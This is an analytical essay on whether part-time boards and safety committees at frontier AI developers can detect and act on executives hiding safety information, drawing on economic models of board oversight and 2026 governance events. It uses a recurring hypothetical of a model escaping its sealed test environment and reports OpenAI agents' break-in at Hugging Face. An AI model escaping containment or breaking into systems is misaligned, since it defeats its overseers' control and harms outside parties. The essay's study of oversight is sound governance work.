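# Can part-time overseers detect and act on concealment by better-informed AI executives?

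## What boards do, who oversees AI executives, and what counts as concealment

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise its executives. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, the directors' job includes unusual questions, such as whether a new product could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. The executives usually hear about such dangers first because the engineers and testers work for them. Most of the people who supervise the executives have careers elsewhere. These part-time overseers are directors, trustees or committee members who do not work at the company and give it a limited number of hours a year. Some of them can stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, but they have no reason to act until they learn that something is wrong.

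### What a board does

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law places a company's affairs under the direction of its board. In practice, directors delegate nearly everything to the chief executive. They keep the power to appoint the chief executive, set their pay and dismiss them, usually by a simple majority. They also approve steps that are hard to undo, such as a merger or an issue of new shares. Management normally decides on product launches, which is why overseeing AI safety has required special arrangements.

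Some directors are also executives. An independent director is not part of management and has no tie to the company that a regulator or stock exchange would see as compromising their judgment.

Boards of large companies commonly meet five to ten times a year, for a few hours or a day each time, with committee meetings in between. Including reading time, each director spends perhaps 200 to 300 hours a year on the role, about a tenth of the hours a chief executive works.

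Management writes most of what directors read. The company secretary, an employee, typically settles the agenda with the chair and the chief executive, gathers reports from department heads and sends directors a packet some days before the meeting. For example, a tester records a worrying result, a team leader puts a line about it in a weekly summary, the head of safety decides whether it belongs in the quarterly report, and the chief executive or a deputy reads that report before any director does. Someone shortens the account at every step, mostly for good reasons, since nobody could read everything. Directors can ask for more, talk to employees or hire advisers, but they need to know enough to ask. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them.

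### Who oversees the executives of frontier developers

"Safety board" here means any board, committee or trust responsible for overseeing safety at an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up an unusual one. The table lists the ordinary board committees that handled AI or general risk at Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025. It also includes SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026.

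| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Four part-time members (November 2025) under a professor | Require safety measures, up to halting a release |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four part-time trustees, one seat vacant (November 2026) | Elect and remove four of seven directors; approve certain risk reports |
| Anthropic: board | Executives and part-time outside directors, two of whom form a safety and risk committee | Dismiss the chief executive; approve certain risk reports |
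| Google (Alphabet): board, with an audit and compliance committee | Mostly part-time outside directors | Ordinary board powers; two founders hold most of the votes |
| Meta: board, with an audit and risk committee | Mostly part-time outside directors | Ordinary board powers; the chief executive holds most of the votes |
| Microsoft: board, with a public policy committee whose remit takes in responsible AI | Mostly part-time outside directors | Ordinary board powers; no shareholder has control |
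| SpaceX: board | Directors including Musk, the chief executive | Ordinary board powers; Musk holds most of the votes |

Shareholders choose directors, so a board that dismisses a chief executive who holds most of the votes can expect that person to replace its directors.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business, OpenAI PBC. The business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces this structure to a reorganization in October 2025. Under an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general at the time, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

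The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The other members in November 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode from that month, all four were part-time volunteers, and the committee had no permanent staff. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board.

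Kolter and Christiano have no vote on the board of OpenAI PBC, but many of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both. The sitting CEOs of two banks, Nubank and BNY, joined both in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

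Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold a special share, rather than a nonprofit parent. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) found from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of that vote. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company.

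None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names them as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat fell vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems a fair description of its members. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the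 trust.

The board sits below the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists its members in October 2026 as the chief executive Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, and three directors elected by the trust. One of the trust's seats was empty. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reported that two of the trust's directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, made up the safety and risk committee. It also reported that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Stock exchange rules would normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

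At both companies, the chief executive is among the first to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's internal rules give the decision to Altman or a delegate, subject to the SSC. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the company's safety policy judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the trust only in certain cases, chiefly when its argument for going ahead is that it adds little to the risks other developers already pose. The overseers are therefore checking the decision of an executive whose candor may be in doubt.

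### Five ways for a board not to hear

Concealment means knowingly keeping material information from an overseer. Information is material if it could change what a reasonable overseer decides.

Suppose that a developer plans to release a model on Thursday, and that its safety committee meets on the Monday before. In one of twelve safety tests, the model found a way out of the sealed environment in which engineers were running it. The committee could clear the release without having heard about this in any of five ways:

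- False statement: the chief executive tells the committee that the model passed all twelve tests.
- Omission: the chief executive knows about the escape, presents the launch plan and does not bring up testing.
- Selective reporting: the chief executive takes the committee through the eleven good results in detail, and every figure is correct.
- Delay: the chief executive waits until the following Monday, when the model is already on sale, and then gives a full account of the escape.
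- Ignorance: an engineer logged the escape as a software fault and told nobody senior. The chief executive tells the committee, sincerely, that there is no sign of trouble.

An executive who does not know has concealed nothing, even if what they told the board was untrue.

A false statement is fairly easy to recognize once the facts are out, but someone still has to show that the speaker knew it was false. Omission, selective reporting and delay are harder to judge, because honest executives do these things too. A developer may run thousands of tests on a model, and a report that included them all would be useless. Waiting a week to find out whether the escape was real might be good practice, or it might be a way to avoid disclosing it on Thursday. Whether any of this amounts to concealment depends on what the executive knew and why they withheld it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in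 2023, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which could mean false statements, omissions, selective reporting or delay.

Ignorance is hard to tell from concealment for a simple reason. What the committee observes is that nobody mentioned the escape on Monday and that word of it arrived later from somewhere else. It would observe exactly that if the chief executive had hidden the test, and exactly that if the chief executive had never heard of it. In terms of probability:

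P(silence | executive hid it) ≈ P(silence | executive did not know) ≈ 1

The ratio of the two is about 1, so the silence alone should not change the committee's odds between the two explanations. Directors will see a lie or a mix-up depending on whether they already trusted the chief executive. To tell which it was, the committee needs evidence of what the executive knew, such as who received the test log, who attended the meeting where the engineers discussed it, and when the first message about it was sent to senior management. That evidence is inside the company, mostly in systems that management controls.

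The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the chief executive hid the test, the board may need to dismiss them, and until then it needs a source of information that does not depend on them. Better reporting from engineers to the chief executive would not help, since the chief executive already knew. If the chief executive did not know, the board needs to fix the reporting line with a rule on which test results must be reported, how fast and to whom. Without that rule, a successor would be just as badly informed. The board may still conclude that a competent executive would have known, but that is a judgment about performance, and announcing it as dishonesty would be a false accusation.

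In an intermediate case, an executive can arrange not to know about bad results, for example by letting staff understand that they should not put them in writing. A board has good reason to treat this as a question of honesty, but it would need evidence about the arrangement as well as the test.

### Hard and soft information

Economists who study bank lending distinguish hard information, which a loan officer can put in a file, from soft information, which the officer picks up over years of dealing with a borrower. Hard information consists of figures and records that a third party can check, such as accounts, test results or the time stamp on an incident report, and it means much the same to a reader who was not there. Soft information consists of impressions and reports that are difficult to verify, such as a colleague's view that the chief executive is not entirely truthful, or an engineer's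 sense that a safety review was rushed. It loses much of its value when passed on, because that value depends on who holds the view and how well they know the people involved.

Part-time overseers have trouble getting soft information, which comes mostly from working alongside people. Hard information reaches them more easily and protects them well against false statements. If an executive says a model passed all its tests, a director with the test log can see that it failed one of twelve. Hard information protects them much less against omission, since they can't check a record they don't know exists. Often, only soft information, such as a remark from a departing employee, would lead a director to look for the log.

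Some of the hard information about AI also depends more on judgment than it appears to. The rate of dangerous answers in a safety test, for example, depends on how hard the testers tried to provoke them and how they scored borderline ones. A director can verify that the testers recorded a particular rate and still not know whether it is reassuring.

### Finding out and acting

To deal with concealment, part-time overseers have to be able to detect it and then act on it. To detect it, they need to get the information in time, understand what it means, and be able to tell an executive who hid something from one who did not know. In the example above, an overseer who learns of the escape on Friday is too late to stop the release.

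The other question is whether overseers can act on what they find. They need a legal power that fits the problem and the courage to use it against people who know the business better, and their decision must hold after investors, employees and customers react. Sharma asks who can insist on a delay that would make the company miss its revenue target, and whether the delay would survive the chief executive's objection.

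An overseer may have the power to act on concealment without being able to detect it, or the reverse. A committee with full legal power to halt a release will approve a dangerous one if nobody tells it about the failed test. A director who knows about the test, but whom the chief executive has enough votes to remove, may be able to do little more than resign and explain why.

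## The case that part-time directors can neither see concealment nor stop it

Skeptics think part-time directors rarely find out what an executive is hiding, and that when they do, they lose the fight that follows. The first claim is based on an economic model and on the hours directors work. The second comes mostly from people who have sat on OpenAI's board or worked at AI companies.

### Why the right to decide is not enough

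Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. The classic account of how different people can hold the two is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). Its first example is a board of directors and its management.

In their model, a board and a chief executive can carry out one of several projects, or none. For a frontier developer, the projects might be different plans for releasing a new AI model. At the start the plans all look alike to both, and some are so bad that neither would pick a plan at random.

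The board and the chief executive then each try to learn more. The board has probability E of learning what every plan is worth, and the chief executive has probability e. Learning takes effort, and neither can be certain of success. At a real company, e is likely to be much higher than E because the chief executive works there and the directors do not.

The chief executive then recommends a plan and the board chooses. A board that has informed itself picks its own favorite, which is worth B to it. A board that has not can only go by the recommendation, and the chief executive recommends the plan that suits the chief executive. On average that plan is worth αB to the board, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the board approves. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, it can expect

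E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Suppose the board has a 10 percent chance of being informed (E = 0.1), the chief executive has a 90 percent chance (e = 0.9), and the executive's preferred choice is also the board's half the time (α = 0.5). The board makes its own choice 10 percent of the time. The chief executive's choice goes through 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and in the remaining 9 percent neither is informed and nothing happens. The board's expected payoff is 0.1B + 0.81 × 0.5B, or about 0.5B. If it refused every proposal it had not checked, it would get only 0.1B. The board therefore does better to approve proposals it cannot judge, even though it would have chosen differently half the time, and the same would be true of a board with more conscientious directors.

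In the model, the board investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B, the gain from being informed. With e at 0.9, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.55B to 0.19B. So the board investigates less when it trusts the chief executive more, which is reasonable if the trust is justified. But real directors have only an impression of α, and an executive with something to hide has a strong incentive to improve that impression.

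Aghion and Tirole then ask whether a subordinate will volunteer information that makes the superior's investigation easier, such as which of twelve safety tests deserves a closer look. If b is what the chief executive gains from their favorite plan, an informed board's choice gives the executive βb on average, where β is the executive's counterpart of α. If the board stays uninformed, the executive gets their own way with probability e, which is worth eb on average. The executive therefore gains from speaking up only if β is greater than e. An executive with a 90 percent chance of knowing the answers would gain from speaking up only if the board's choice gave them more than 90 percent as much as their own.

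In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, executives stay silent because the board can overrule them. An executive whom nobody could overrule would lose nothing by sharing what they knew, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in richer versions of the model. They also find that being subordinate can make people more forthcoming when interests coincide closely enough. Giving a safety board a veto may therefore make executives more open if they share the board's interests and more secretive if their interests conflict with it.

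Deadlines weaken oversight further. A superior who starts investigating only when a proposal arrives must weigh the chance of learning something against the harm from delay, and the shorter the product's useful life, the more cursory the investigation. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. They also suggest, without a formal model, that a subordinate whose project would not survive scrutiny might submit it late, so a superior who understood this would treat lateness as a warning.

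The basic model assumes that a plan the board would not have chosen is still no worse for it than doing nothing. That assumption fits AI safety badly, because a dangerous release could be far worse. If an unwanted plan instead brings the board a loss of L, approving a plan without checking it is worthwhile only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L. With α at 0.9, the board should refuse once the possible loss is more than nine times the gain, even though there is a 90% chance that it would have chosen the plan itself.

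Aghion and Tirole deal with harmful projects in a footnote. If the information is hard, an uninformed board can withhold approval until management produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A veto can therefore extract information as well as discourage it. This is probably the best answer to the skeptics that the model allows. But directors would have to know what evidence to demand, since a request for "the test results" could still get them only the eleven good ones.

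### About a tenth of one executive's time

The time directors give to the job limits how much they can learn. NACD, the American association of corporate directors, reports on its *Surveys & Benchmarking* page that independent directors gave more than 300 hours a year in its 2025 survey, up from less than 250 a decade earlier. In one survey by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, the average for public companies was 321 hours, but only 95 directors, from public and private companies combined, answered the question. The public-company figure was 242 in the firm's 2024 survey. In both Spencer Stuart surveys, the figure for private companies was about 150.

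Suppose that a chief executive works 60 hours a week for 48 weeks a year. A director who gives 300 hours then works

300 ÷ (60 × 48) = 300 ÷ 2,880 ≈ 0.10

or about a tenth as much. At 242 hours the share is 8 percent, and at 150 it is 5 percent.

Directors spend most of those hours on other things, such as accounts, pay and strategy. The audit committee, which checks the accounts, takes up more of their time than the other main committees. Of the public company directors who answered Spencer Stuart's survey, 43 percent spent six hours a month or more on audit work. If four members of a safety committee each spent six hours a month on it, they would put in a total of 288 hours a year, again a tenth of one executive's time, and much of that would go to reading the same packet.

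Directors might also leave the reading to one another. Aghion and Tirole show that when several equal owners share the benefit of checking, each has less reason to do it. Having more owners can make up for this, but only if checking gets harder so steeply that one person could not do it all. Members of a safety committee share credit rather than profit, but they seem to face much the same temptation.

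Directors would also have new launches to review often. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches in his three and a half years at the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That is an average of at least one launch every three and a half months, so a committee that met quarterly would have roughly one meeting per launch.

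Giving directors more hours would help only up to a point. NACD warns that beyond some limit, extra time raises questions about a director's independence. A director who spends three days a week at the company and lives on the fee starts to resemble the managers they are supposed to check.

Still, hours are a poor measure of the chance of catching concealment. Comparing a test log with management's summary of it might take an afternoon, which a director with 300 hours can spare if something has prompted them to ask for the log. The statistics on who uncovers fraud are a better test of whether part-time directors ever catch concealment.

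### Knowing and still losing

Suppose the directors do find out. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without approval and the superior can intervene afterward. Because intervening has drawbacks, the superior does so only when the stakes outweigh them.

Directors who dismiss a chief executive have to contend with employees, investors and business partners who may want the executive back, whether or not they think the executive is honest. Employees may own shares that lose value if the company does badly. Investors have paid for growth that the chief executive promised them. A partner that supplies computing power, or sells the company's models to its own customers, has made plans that depend on the next release.

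Directors will seldom be certain that an executive is concealing something. If they put the probability of concealment at p, and acting would avert a loss of L when they are right, acting is worthwhile only if pL exceeds the harm that acting would cause. At even odds, L must be more than twice that harm. An executive can therefore become safer by keeping the evidence ambiguous, which lowers p, or by keeping the staff loyal, which increases the harm from acting. A board that struggles to get information will usually have a low p, so difficulty in detecting concealment also makes acting harder to justify.

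Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, an essay for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recalled joining the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a blueprint for others. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, and that it didn't work there. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, the nonprofit stayed in charge when the company set up a for-profit arm to raise capital, and the board's mandate was to uphold the mission.

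They took part in the fight they describe, and one company is a small sample. Their weakest claim, though, seems to be that OpenAI was the most favorable case. Its board had an unusually high-minded mandate and full legal control, but the company depended on outsiders for money and computing power. A board with a more ordinary mandate, at a company less dependent on any one partner, might hold out better. Their account of what went wrong at OpenAI could be right and still not settle the matter for every other developer.

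In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that leading developers signed in September 2026. The developers committed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but nothing in the accord is legally binding. The three writers, who describe themselves as having worked inside a frontier developer and helped AI whistleblowers speak out, argue that under such a regime a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest."

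Much of the evidence from Koch and his co-authors concerns OpenAI. Two days after signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. It accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, and they deny going beyond their jobs. Koch and his co-authors also write that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only after Hugging Face had announced it. They say OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

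All of this concerns what OpenAI told the public, Congress and outside evaluators. It doesn't show that executives kept anything from the directors, who could have known about every incident when it happened. It is still indirectly relevant to boards, because if employees believe they can lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator, some will probably hesitate before calling a director.

### What the skeptics would put in the board's place

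Toner and McCauley want governments to start developing laws now. A legal duty binds whoever runs the company, so employees and investors gain nothing by forcing out the directors who tried to enforce it.

Koch and his co-authors complain that the company decides what outsiders see. Fixing that would require compulsory inspection and legal protection for employees who talk to the inspectors.

In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken," an essay that *The Atlantic* published in October 2026, Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which Reuters describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He asked instead for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The layers are meant to ensure that no single human mistake can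 cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do."

His complaint is about the company more than its directors, but it helps explain why adding overseers may achieve little. Suppose three checks each miss a problem 20 percent of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three consist of people reading the same summary, they all miss any problem it leaves out, and the figure stays near 20 percent. OpenAI's safety committee, the Foundation's board and the board of the business amount to a single check on any fact that reaches them only through management's report.

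OpenAI disputes the charge of carelessness. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," and Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. This is some evidence against Robinson, but it has little bearing on directors, who are supposed to be the safeguard when executives do not pass on bad test results.

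### Outsiders know less too

The best reply to the skeptics is that a regulator would face the same difficulty. The 1997 model does not require the overseer to sit inside the company, and Aghion and Tirole list a supranational authority and a country among their examples. E may well be lower for a regulator than for a board. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies building the models. fathomai, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, likewise treats access to that knowledge as the reason private firms have to take part in oversight, but argues that only government can supply democratic accountability. A regulator also has several developers to watch, and in the model a superior with more subordinates learns less about each.

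Executives could also have a stronger motive to stay silent with a regulator than with a board. They volunteer information only if the overseer's choice would suit them nearly as well as their own, and a regulator's choice will probably suit them less than a board's. Koch and his co-authors report an example that counts against their own side. When members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents, it refused to tell them, even though Congress can do more to an AI company than any director can.

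They might have got one with a subpoena, however, and the reply doesn't hold beyond this point. A law can compel a company to hand over documents and make it a crime to falsify them. Inspectors can also do the job full time. One who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks puts in 1,920 hours, more than the combined 1,800 hours of six directors who work 300 each. And employees who threaten to resign put much less pressure on a regulator than on a board, which has to keep the company running.

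Compulsory inspection should work best against misconduct that a rule can define in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model, in which nobody knows at first which project is best, with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone already knows what counts as wrong. In those cases, more checking reliably improves behavior. Hiding a failed test resembles embezzlement if a rule already specifies which results the company must report and to whom. Without such a rule, an inspector would have to argue with executives about what was worth mentioning, just as a director would.

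The skeptics' case is therefore stronger on power than on information. An overseer outside the company would have more time and more power, but would still need a source of information that does not go through the chief executive. The commentary in Fortune suggests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise, but lack a system that requires and rewards their work. Such evaluators could report to a board as easily as to a government.

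## The case that boards can do both, through their own information or through executives' trust

Two groups think part-time overseers can detect concealment and act on it. One wants boards to have a second source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. The other thinks chief executives tell a board more when it is less inclined to interfere. These approaches conflict, because a board that sends in auditors may lose the chief executive's trust, while a board that relies on the chief executive to be open has little way of checking whether that reliance is justified.

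### An auditor who reports to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) made an early and detailed case for giving boards a second source of information. Internal auditors check whether a company's methods of managing risk work. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Most listed companies use some version of this arrangement. The people who make and sell the product carry the main responsibility for its risks. Specialists in fields such as compliance and security both support and challenge them, and the auditors assess the work of both groups.

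In the case of the model that found a way out of its sealed environment in one of twelve tests, an auditor would compare the list of tests the engineers ran with the list that reached the safety committee, then ask who left one out and when that person learned the result. The auditor wouldn't need to be a better tester than the engineers to do this. The comparison and questions could expose omission and selective reporting. They would also produce the evidence needed to tell an executive who hid the test from one who never heard of it.

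Delay is harder to catch, because an auditor who visits once a quarter will probably miss something that management holds back for a week. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that audits go out of date if they are too rare, but disrupt work if they are too frequent. It also notes that outside auditors may be more independent than employees, but giving them access to an unreleased model creates a security risk.

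Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer could then raise a concern with someone outside their chain of command without having to call a director.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice. The last problem seems especially serious in AI, because an AI safety auditor has much less to compare a company's practices with than a financial auditor, who can check accounts against a recognized accounting standard. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but some of that association may arise because companies that take honesty seriously probably also spend more on auditors.

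### What campaigners asked of OpenAI in 2026

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks whether OpenAI is keeping the promises it made to state attorneys general when it restructured, proposed a version of the idea in September 2026. Those promises require OpenAI PBC to give the nonprofit the resources and people it reasonably needs for its mission. The group sees no public evidence that the SSC has dedicated staff, so it wants OpenAI to publish the committee's funding, staff numbers and access to OpenAI's technology. It also wants to know how the committee heard about safety incidents, what it did in response, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

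The group also asked that the nonprofit have an independent chief executive with expertise in oversight and a second director who sits only on its board. Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to have met the request for a second director.

Most of these are demands for public disclosure, and publishing the size of the SSC's staff would not give the committee any staff. The question about incidents is useful, though, because the answer would show whether the committee learned of them from management, its own people or the news.

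There is some evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can already get information by withholding its approval. In 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever halted a release. In 2026 he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," and that the committee's requests for information or more data had held up a model on many other occasions. Kolter said nobody pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

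That fits Aghion and Tirole's point that a veto can extract information. But it is one overseer's testimony, and it covers only requests that the committee knew to make, since there can be no pushback on questions that were never asked.

### Why an executive might tell a friendly board more

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) argued that a board which polices its chief executive too hard may learn less. The executives in Aghion and Tirole's model seldom had reason to volunteer information. Adams and Ferreira give theirs another reason to talk, which is that the board offers useful advice. Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper sets out the steps:

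1. Shareholders pick a board with a degree of independence I, between 0 and 1. A more independent board finds it easier to go against the chief executive.
2. The chief executive learns which set of plans is worth considering. With probability c, the board can learn this only from the chief executive, who decides whether to tell.
3. The directors have time to investigate one set of plans. If they know the right one, they find out which plan in it is best. Otherwise they learn nothing useful.
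4. The board tries to impose its own choice. If it succeeds, the chief executive loses control of the decision, which is worth b to them. If it fails, the chief executive decides after hearing its advice.

Let M be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best plan without useful advice, and V the uncertainty that remains after an informed board has given its advice. (Both are variances, so a higher number means a worse guess.) An informed board tries harder to take over the decision because it knows what it would do instead. Its chance of succeeding is higher than an uninformed board's by I × V. The chief executive tells the board if

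M − V ≥ I × V × (b − V)

The left side is the value of better advice. The right side is the added risk of losing control, multiplied by how much that loss would hurt. V is subtracted from b because an executive who is going to be overruled would still prefer the board to know what it is doing.

Suppose the best plan could lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes M about 0.083, and the chief executive's favorite plan is 0.05 away from the board's. An informed board's advice cuts the uncertainty to about 0.016. If control is worth 10 to the chief executive, informing a fully independent board (I = 1) brings better advice worth 0.067 but an expected loss of control worth 0.16, so the chief executive says nothing. If I is 0.4, the expected loss falls to 0.064 and the chief executive shares the information. The friendlier board then overrules the chief executive nearly three times as often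 as an uninformed, fully independent board would.

According to Adams and Ferreira, the board doesn't simply punish silence because directors spend too little time at the firm to know what they should have heard, and because the chief executive may have had nothing to tell. If it is likely enough that the chief executive had nothing to tell, punishing silence does more harm than good. The safety committee faced the same difficulty with the unreported test.

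The argument for trust depends heavily on the chief executive wanting the board's advice. If the advice is useless, V equals M and the left side is zero. A chief executive who cares much about control would then tell only a board that never intervened, and telling that board would protect nobody. Adams and Ferreira set this case aside as uninteresting, but it may be common in AI safety. Kolter and Christiano could probably help engineers think about how a model got out of its test environment. A director from banking could advise well on a stock market listing, but a chief executive might eagerly seek that advice without mentioning the test.

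The chief executive in the model also never lies and has done nothing wrong. They only decide whether to share what they know about the company's options. An executive who has already hidden a failed test has more at stake, because even a friendly board might dismiss them for it.

### What happens to powerful chief executives in uncertain times

How much executives tell their boards is hard to observe, so the evidence for the friendly-board view is indirect. Zheng (2022), in *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times*, studied 2,732 listed American companies and 900 forced dismissals at them from 1999 to 2020. The main analysis classed chief executives as powerful if they also chaired the board. Zheng measured uncertainty in each industry by how much share prices swung and, separately, by how many companies left the stock exchange in a given year.

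When uncertainty increased by one standard deviation, the yearly risk of dismissal fell by about half a percentage point for powerful chief executives relative to other chief executives. That is sizable, since on average only 2.3 percent of powerful chief executives lost their jobs in a year.

Zheng concludes that boards keep powerful chief executives because such executives are more useful in uncertain times. Zheng did not find that their companies did worse in those times or that their pay rose, one of which would be expected if they were exploiting a crisis to make themselves hard to remove. In the stock market crash of February and March 2020, companies whose chief executive also chaired the board had returns 2.8 percentage points higher than the rest.

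Zheng then tests whether they are more useful because they share more with their boards, splitting companies by how well outside analysts could forecast their earnings. The fall in dismissals appeared only at companies whose earnings were hard to forecast, where directors presumably depend most on what the chief executive tells them. Zheng takes this as a sign of better information sharing.

But a board would also dismiss its chief executive less often if information was being hidden from it, especially at a company that outsiders found hard to assess. The performance results count against this explanation, although they cover the whole sample and measure only profits, sales and share prices. A chief executive could hide a safety problem for years without hurting any of these. Zheng also finds that dismissals fell only where directors held many other board seats. Zheng argues that busy directors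 benefit from an executive who can act fast without them, but a skeptic would say that busy directors notice less.

In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a board's membership and its actions influence each other. A correlation between the two may therefore reflect how companies choose directors as much as how directors behave. For example, directors might make a chief executive chair because they already trust that person, who then shares no more information than before.

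### Whether the chief executive deserves the trust

Advocates of trust need some way to know when it is misplaced. In the Musk trial, Altman called himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Musk's lawyer questioned him about a former director's testimony that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying," according to DW. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* names Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, among the witnesses who said he did not always tell the truth.

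All of this is testimony, and the trial's outcome does not settle whether Altman was candid with his directors. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

A serving chair's opinion would not settle the question either. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and was also a witness, can know what Altman told the directors, but he is badly placed to know what, if anything, Altman left out. A director whom an executive had deceived would vouch for that executive as sincerely as a director who had been told everything.

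### Giving a friendly board a second source

A second source of information lowers the probability that the board can learn something only from the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira find that as this probability falls, fewer companies do best with a friendly board. They expected laws that make executives certify their accounts to have this effect, because directors with more hard information find it more difficult to approve decisions without scrutiny. They also warn that making boards more independent will not improve oversight unless directors get better access to information, and Schuett agrees.

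In the worked example, a fully independent board that hears nothing from the chief executive does better than a friendlier one only if c is below about 0.3 percent, so the second source would have to be almost perfect. But that result depends heavily on how weak boards are in the model. Even a fully independent and fully informed board gets its way less than a tenth of the time, so its independence isn't worth much. The SSC has a contractual power to halt a release and should get its way more often than that, so a less than perfect source could still justify a tougher committee.

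A company can also split the work between two boards, as German companies do, with one advising the chief executive and the other monitoring. In the model, the chief executive confides in the advisers because they cannot overrule anyone, while the monitors are fully independent and rely mostly on their own sources. If the chief executive values control highly enough, two boards work better than a single friendly one.

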